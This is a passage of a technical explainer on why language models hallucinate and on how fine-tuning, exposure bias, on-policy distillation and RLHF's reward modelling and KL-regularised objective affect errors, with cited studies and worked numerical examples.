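Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that had no basis in what it knew. Later experiments point to other causes. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning it on questions. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as degree subject, involved unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it knew. Even a few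 unfamiliar examples seriously reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar ones of the same type.

The model now attended less to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. The damage also spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when they meant something different. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on unfamiliar people and added some familiar ones at the end. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. Accuracy recovered even for types of fact that the added examples didn't cover, so the model had probably not lost the facts.

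In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested Schulman's explanation directly. They taught the same small model that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random codes. If learning to answer without knowledge caused the harm, both kinds of name should have caused it, since the model knew nothing about either. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes reduced it by at most four. Partly realistic names had intermediate effects in a smaller test. The researchers concluded that new facts mostly interfere with the model's internal representations of similar names.

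The researchers also prevented most of the damage while still training on demonstrations. In a test with real facts, half of them new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model to the current one cut the drop to about two points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. RLHF uses a similar penalty, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the drop was 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

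If Kaplan and colleagues are right, the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found is weak evidence for the knowledge-mismatch argument. But it isn't evidence against the argument either, because the experiments measured errors on facts the model had known, while Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions it could never answer. The training data also contained no examples of abstaining for the model to follow. More direct evidence comes from a 2024 finding by Katie Kang and colleagues, reported by Gekhman and colleagues, that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar questions in its training data were answered.

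### Matching "I don't know" to the gaps

If models behave that way, the training data should use "I don't know" as the answer wherever the model lacks the real one. Goldberg thought that supervised training could not do this reliably, because nobody knows which facts the model has learned. Schulman similarly held that SFT can teach a model to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so requires reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues, however, had already estimated which facts their model had learned. They took a dataset in which half the facts were ones the model had not learned and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know".

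With early stopping, the model trained on the original dataset answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled dataset answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling therefore reduced false answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and correct answers from 43% to about 36%. After 50 epochs, accuracy on answered questions was unchanged with relabelling but had fallen to 38.8% without it.

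Goldberg's claim that a truthful model requires reinforcement learning is therefore too strong, at least for short factual questions. But the demonstrators could not have written these labels from their own knowledge. The researchers had to sample the model's answers and compare them with the correct ones, so the method uses SFT but still relies on feedback about the model's own output. A model with different knowledge would need new labels.

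Testing a model this way takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their data, even with correct short answers to check against. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some known and some not, and they left that case to future work. According to their paper, Meta did align the instruction data for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining.

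Developers also have to decide how often a model must get a fact right before they count it as known. Here, one correct answer out of 170 was enough, so some demonstrations still taught the model to answer questions it would usually get wrong. This may be one reason why 38% of the relabelled model's answers were false. But keeping only the facts that a model always gets right isn't ideal either. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on a single category of fact, accuracy was highest, at 43.6%, with facts for which the model's most probable answer was correct in some prompts but not others, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

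For the labels to carry over to new questions, a model also needs some internal sign of whether it can answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sign for a related task in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models both answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each response, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. Given one question of each kind, the difference between these scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time, on average.

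Yet the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used selected parts of the models' internal activity was 12.2 percentage points better than the models at deciding whether to answer, so the models contain some useful information that they don't use by default. However, these questions were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document, and detecting that is different from detecting that a model never learned a fact, such as somebody's birthday.

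### Why clean data still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining teaches a model to make things up, even if the training text contains no errors. One of the readers who objected to Goldberg's essay assumed that it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

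Suppose that half of the statements to be classified come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the share that the classifier gets wrong. The probability that the model generates an error is then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

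The proof splits twice the classifier's error rate into the share of errors it accepts and the share of training text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model gives accepted errors a total probability at least equal to their share of all errors. The total probability it gives rejected statements is within $\delta$ of their share of the training text. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, because each rejected statement has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and errors account for the rest.

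Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the training text always gives a date and the model has never seen a person's birthday, it cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. The classifier is then wrong about half the time, and the bound implies that nearly every date the model generates for that person is false.

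To estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample of ten statements about birthdays contains five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements concern somebody who appears only once, so the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many it never saw.

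The full theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others. With probability of at least 99%, a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With $s$ at 20%, $\delta$ at zero and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it is 18%. For a dataset the size of InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, the bound would guarantee nothing, so it is mainly about pretraining.

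The bound also depends on $\delta$ being small, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a form of calibration. They expect pretraining to make it small, because otherwise just scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss. Gao uses the word differently in claiming that imitation produces miscalibrated models, so the two claims are compatible. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has well-calibrated probabilities. But when it generates one of those dates as a plain statement, the statement sounds certain and is almost always false. Gao was concerned with this mismatch.

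Kalai and colleagues don't think fabrication is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. Later training can move a model away from the distribution of ordinary text, though they argue that benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for abstaining. Relabelled demonstrations also change the text the model has to fit. The model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, but it may be able to learn to say "I don't know" when the name is unfamiliar.

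## What goes wrong when a model continues its own text?

During training, a model predicts each token of a demonstration from the tokens that a person wrote before it. When the model generates an answer, it predicts each token from the ones it has already produced. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias because training never exposes the model to its own text. Stiennon and colleagues called it "distributional shift during sampling", the third cause they named.

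An imperfect model will sooner or later write something that no demonstrator would have written. The demonstrations contain no examples of how to continue from there, so a second mistake may be more likely than the first. A model that matched people perfectly would not have this problem, since its text would be indistinguishable from theirs.

### How errors compound

The theory comes from robotics. A careful driver never drifts towards the verge, so a car that learns from recordings of that driver has no examples of how to steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, build on an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a learner makes a mistake with probability $e$ in the situations an expert gets into, and that each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

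$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

A short calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it gets that step and all the later ones wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) = T - \frac{(1-e)\left(1-(1-e)^T\right)}{e}$$

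If $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the learner completes all 100 steps without a mistake with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and gets about 37 steps wrong on average. The bound $T^2e$ is 100, which is no help for a task of 100 steps, but it gives the right rate of growth for shorter tasks. The learner averages 0.53 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 1.97 in a task of 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the average number of wrong steps. If the learner recovered at once from every mistake, it would get only $Te = 1$ step in 100 wrong on average.

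Ross and colleagues also give a bound for a learner whose error rate is $e$ in the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uTe$$

The proof works by letting the learner keep control for one more step before the expert takes over. The extra step adds at most $u$, and only if the learner makes a mistake there, so $T$ such steps add at most $uTe$. When a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, $u$ is 1 and the learner loses one step in 100. But if a single mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

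In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

In text, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. A person who made independent mistakes at a constant rate of 1% would do just as badly, so the figure of 0.37 is not by itself evidence of exposure bias. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this calculation to argue against language models in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors in text are not independent, since a model can refer back to what it has written, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence. Exposure bias, by contrast, implies that the error rate rises after a mistake.

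### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

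The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors but less accurate when it did, so length alone does not explain their drop in accuracy.

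Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may direct a model toward success rather than toward a likely continuation. However, the history left out these models' earlier reasoning, and this omission may have made each turn more independent. Removing earlier turns helped the other models too, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

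A model that makes a mistake early in an answer may go on to justify it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false explanations as wrong when given them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

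Telling the models to think step by step prevented most of the wrong answers, because they no longer had to give an answer before writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT had already been trained on its own samples through RLHF, but this was not enough to stop it from justifying its mistakes.

However, a model that states a wrong fact can't always supply the correct one. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced errors by about as much, and the models could correctly answer only two of the 111 questions. The first claim clearly affects what follows, but whether it was true made no detectable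 difference here. Some of the improvement may also come from selection, since the researchers had chosen answers that built on an error, and a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors.

### Why do models repeat themselves?

Exposure bias only partly explains the familiar problem of repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) describes how beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, got stuck in a loop. Sampling from the model's full distribution avoided the loop but produced text that was hard to understand and included an invented bird species called "umidauda". In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute repetition to the likelihood objective itself, which they say gives too much probability to repeats and common words. They reduced repetition by training the model to make unwanted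 continuations less likely, and it still predicted human text about as well as before.

Loops have returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. When the models always chose the most probable token, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in only 4%.

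The explanation starts with a step that is hard for the student to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the student cannot tell the right step from four others, maximum likelihood makes it split the 70% evenly among the five. Each step gets 14%, so restating the fact becomes the most probable choice. After restating it, the student faces much the same decision again.

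The student would make this error after the teacher's text as well as after its own, so exposure bias doesn't start the loop. But it can make the loop harder to leave, because a model assigns a phrase higher probability each time it repeats it. Raising the temperature largely removes the loops, though the students' responses remain longer than the teacher's. A low temperature helps suppress rare careless answers, but it can also cause loops in long responses.

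### When does the quadratic cost disappear?

The first bound takes the error rate $e$ as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead worked out how good a learner becomes after maximum likelihood training on $n$ demonstrations. With $J$ now standing for reward instead of cost, and for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

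$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. The length $T$ does not appear, so if the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, longer answers need not be any harder to imitate. If every token can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $T$ and the loss grows linearly with length rather than quadratically.

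The proof works with whole answers instead of single steps. The learner's and expert's texts are identical until the learner first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever one is writing. Maximum likelihood training makes this chance small for the whole answer, however long it is. With a 10% chance, even if every departure ruined the entire answer, the learner would lose an average of 10 tokens in a 100-token answer, or 20 in a 200-token answer.

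This requires that the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The expert's consistency also matters. Human writers vary, and if every token counts, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the text's length. In the worst case, the same growth occurs even when the learner can consult the expert as it goes, so exposure bias isn't the cause. Experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with the theory, and experiments with small language models mostly did, though less clearly.

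Querying the expert can still help a great deal when the demonstrations are unreliable. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theoretical result for the case where a known random process has corrupted some of the expert's actions. The number of demonstrations that plain imitation needs may then grow exponentially with length, while a learner that can query the expert needs only polynomially many.

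The least realistic condition is that the model can represent the expert exactly. It fails when a small model imitates a large one, or when the expert has information the model lacks, like the location of the prize in the frog example. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then grow with length again. If the best available model has squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, maximum likelihood may choose one with squared distance on the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$. The paper also proves that every objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case, even if it trains the learner on its own states, so switching to the model's own text does not guarantee a fix.

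In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about whether a language model can learn to recover by practising on its own mistakes, since it usually cannot delete what it has written. This makes $u$ large in the second bound, because even an expert cannot turn an answer with a false opening into a flawless one.

The doubt matters less when a model can correct its mistakes in later text. It can write that its last statement was wrong, and a model that reasons before answering can abandon a bad line of thought after using some extra tokens. Training a model on its own text can also make the first mistake less common, which helps even when the model can't recover from one. GPT-4 would not have had to justify its wrong answer about 9677 if it had done the arithmetic before writing "No".

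### Training on the model's own samples

RLHF reduces exposure bias because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own samples. A score for the complete answer can also discourage an opening that tends to end badly. But the sampling itself removes the mismatch between training and generation, and a learned reward is only one way to grade the samples.

On-policy distillation uses a stronger model instead. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns by SFT from answers that a teacher model has written, which causes the same mismatch as human demonstrations. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward for a token $y_t$ that follows the prompt $x$ and the student's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$:

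$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the reward is 0.59. If the teacher would have given it only 0.05, the reward is −2.30. Maximising the average total reward minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, which puts the trained model first, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. This method needs no comparisons between answers and no trained reward model.

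*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the method. The first optimises the whole answer, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's ratings as the reward. The second brings the student closer to the teacher at each token separately. The paper calls this version myopic because it ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer.

A teacher model also lets us measure exposure bias, because it can supply probabilities after any text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) sums the per-token divergence between teacher and student, first after reference text and then after the student's own text. The gap between the two totals grew with answer length for a student trained by ordinary distillation to handle both images and text.

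The student can also learn things from its own attempts that good demonstrations leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a student that calls a software tool without a required input and gets an error message. The teacher can then show it how to correct the call, a mistake the teacher might never have made on its own. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found that teachers gave more useful corrections when they started from the student's history, but their continuations were less useful when they had to take over halfway through one of the student's steps.

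The teacher's ratings are not always reliable. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a more capable teacher was not necessarily better for a small student, because a large mismatch between the two could turn the ratings into noise. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested a common explanation for failures on long tasks, compounding error, in which the student's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher cannot judge. In its experiments, the teacher took over late in the student's attempts, where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish tasks from there, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same points. The student's mistakes were therefore often recoverable, but rating one token at a time had not taught it how to recover.

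On-policy distillation also requires a suitable teacher, which a developer training its most capable model may not have. People cannot serve as the teacher directly because they cannot assign a probability to every token, but they can read two finished answers and choose the better one.

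## How do comparisons become a reward, and what does optimising it change?

A labeller's choice between two answers ranks only those two. Reinforcement learning needs a score for any answer the language model might write, including answers that nobody has compared. To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

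The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If one answer has three times the strength of another, judges choose it 75% of the time. Writing the strength as $p = e^r$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative. For two answers to a prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is then

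$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in the softmax margin. A lead of one point means that judges choose the first answer 73% of the time. Two points mean 88%, and three mean 95%. In the other direction, the difference in score is the logarithm of the odds, so if 85% of labellers choose one answer, its lead is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73.

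The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs $r$. Write $y_c$ for the answer that the labeller chose and $y_r$ for the one that the labeller rejected. Training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points and 3.05 when it trails by three. Most of the pressure therefore comes from pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly.

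The reward model is also trained by maximum likelihood, but on people's judgements of text. Training raises the probability of the labellers' choices, just as SFT raises the probability of the writers' words. Swamy and colleagues describe this stage of RLHF as minimising a KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument.

Only differences in score affect the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons cannot determine a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose one by shifting the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their demonstrations. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is bad. Comparisons within each prompt also don't establish that an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

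For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, which are highly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once. In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

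### The objective and its optimum

RLHF then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. On its own, it is highest when the model always gives the single top-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety in trained models to this term and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

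The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues included it to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In practice, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is subtracted from the score of each sampled answer. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.85 loses $0.53\beta$, while an answer whose probability has fallen gains score. Since the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, developers can apply the penalty token by token.

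Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, the log-likelihood of pretraining text, to the objective for the final InstructGPT models because reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard language tests. The best-known early RLHF models were therefore still learning to predict human text while they trained on the reward. More recently, according to Lambert, many developers who train models on checkable answers have dropped the KL penalty.

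A few lines of algebra give the best possible model under this objective. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all possible answers, and define

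$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then equal to

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. The first part doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The same formula, solved for the reward, is the starting point of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

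Suppose a user asks for a date and the reference model has three possible answers. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.850 |
| A made-up date | 0.30 | −2 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.125 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.600$, and dividing its entries by $Z$ gives the last column. The made-up date almost disappears. "I don't know" also becomes less common, although its reward is zero, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \ln Z$, here 0.47. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would leave the last column unchanged, since it would multiply $Z$ and every entry in the fourth column by the same factor.

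The average reward rises from −0.10 to 0.80, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33, so the objective is 0.47. A model that always gave the correct date would have an average reward of 1 but a divergence of 0.69, so its objective would be only 0.31. A weaker penalty moves the optimum closer to always giving the correct date. At $\beta = 0.5$, the correct date has a probability of 0.947 and the made-up one 0.001. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 5$, the probabilities are 0.604 and 0.199, close to those of the reference model.

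The optimised model depends on the reference model as well as the reward, because optimisation multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor set by the reward. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward 6.9 points higher to become equally likely, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

### How training reaches the optimum

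Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for real text, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{164}$ 35-token answers. Training instead samples an answer from the model, scores it with the reward model, and changes the parameters slightly to make that answer more or less likely.

Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward after the KL deduction. The direction in which to change the parameters is

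$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is called the policy gradient. The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and the bracket in front of it determines how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. The number $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it doesn't alter the average direction, because raising the probability of every answer at once is impossible, but it makes the estimate from a small sample much less noisy.

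An SFT update has almost the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

SFT trains on answers from other writers and gives each one a weight of 1, whereas RLHF trains on the model's own answers and can give them negative weights. SFT lowers the probability of bad answers only because probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrations leaves less for other answers. RLHF can sample a specific bad answer and lower its probability directly.

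In the example with three dates, the model begins as a copy of the reference model, so there is no KL deduction yet and the average reward is −0.1. Subtracting this baseline gives the correct date a weight of +1.1, the made-up date −1.9 and "I don't know" +0.1. Sampling the made-up date therefore lowers its probability, while sampling "I don't know" initially raises its probability slightly, because it is better than the model's average answer. As made-up dates become rarer, the average reward rises above zero and "I don't know" becomes worse than average.

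At the optimum, the KL deduction cancels the differences in reward. After the deduction, the reward is 1 − 0.53 for the correct date, −2 + 2.47 for the made-up date and 0 + 0.47 for "I don't know", which all equal 0.47. Since no answer is better than average, the updates cancel on average and the probabilities stay the same.

PPO, the algorithm that Stiennon and Ouyang used, adds another network, the value model, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. This gives each point in the answer its own baseline. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model, so developers can take several update steps on each batch. If the limit is 20% and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled it, the batch can raise that probability to about 0.60, after which the token stops contributing to the update.

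A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not use the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If ten answers to the question about the date included five correct dates, three made-up ones and two refusals, each correct date would get a weight of 0.85, each made-up date −1.46 and each refusal 0.08.

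GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. If a summary has one wrong number, training makes the whole summary less likely, including its good phrases. Those phrases also appear in summaries with the right number, where they get a positive weight, so the errors tend to cancel out over many samples. PPO's value model allows a different weight for each token, which can target the mistake more precisely if the model's estimates are good.

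Negative feedback also applies only to answers that the model samples during training. An error that occurs once in a thousand answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples.

### The two directions of KL divergence

SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \,\|\, \pi)$ and RLHF minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The two methods therefore have different targets and measure the distance to the target in opposite directions.

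To see the effect of direction alone, suppose the target names a large American city, answering "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A very weak model must choose each word independently. With the target first in the divergence, the model must give both cities some probability, because giving either one zero makes the divergence infinite. Its best option is to choose "New" or "Los" at random and then "York" or "Angeles" at random, so half its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". With the model first, giving those nonsense answers any probability makes the divergence infinite, so its best option is to answer "New York" every time or "Los Angeles" every time. The minimum divergence is 0.69 nats in both cases.

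Real language models can use the earlier word "New" when predicting the next one, so they don't make this mistake. But any model too weak to match its target will either write some things that don't belong or leave out some things that do. When a user needs only one answer, leaving out some good answers usually does less harm than writing bad ones, because a user who gets a good summary doesn't miss the other good summaries the model could have written.

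If a model can match its target exactly, minimising the KL divergence in either direction gives the same distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore argues that the usual contrast, in which one direction covers everything and the other seeks a single peak, is too simple. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the target, and with common settings that target is narrow. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, if $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward 0.5 higher makes one answer 148 times as likely relative to another as it was under the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct solution nine times as often as another, and both earn the full reward, the ratio stays at nine to one whatever the value of $\beta$.

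*Beyond Mode Collapse* does attribute the collapse to the direction of the divergence. It argues that GRPO training reinforces the first successful solution the model finds, after which the model stops trying others. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes the result perfect training would reach and the other describes what happens during training. A developer who wants varied answers may have to change both the target and the training method.

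Lambert describes experiments in which models trained with reinforcement learning improved as much on the new task as models trained with SFT, but lost less of their older abilities. One might expect the reverse, because SFT's direction of the KL divergence penalises a model for giving low probability to text in its training data. The proposed explanation is that demonstrations can pull the model towards text it would rarely write, while reinforcement learning only strengthens answers it already gives. In related experiments, the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$).

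### Which part corrects which failure?

Comparisons address the first failure, that likelihood treats serious and trivial errors alike. In the example of the 300 jobs, suppose that 95% of labellers choose a summary with "300" over one with "500", but they split evenly between "cut" and "axed". The best-fitting difference in score is then 2.94 for the number and zero for the verb. This correction depends on labellers checking the number against the news report, and on the wrong number appearing in the samples often enough for someone to compare it with the right one.

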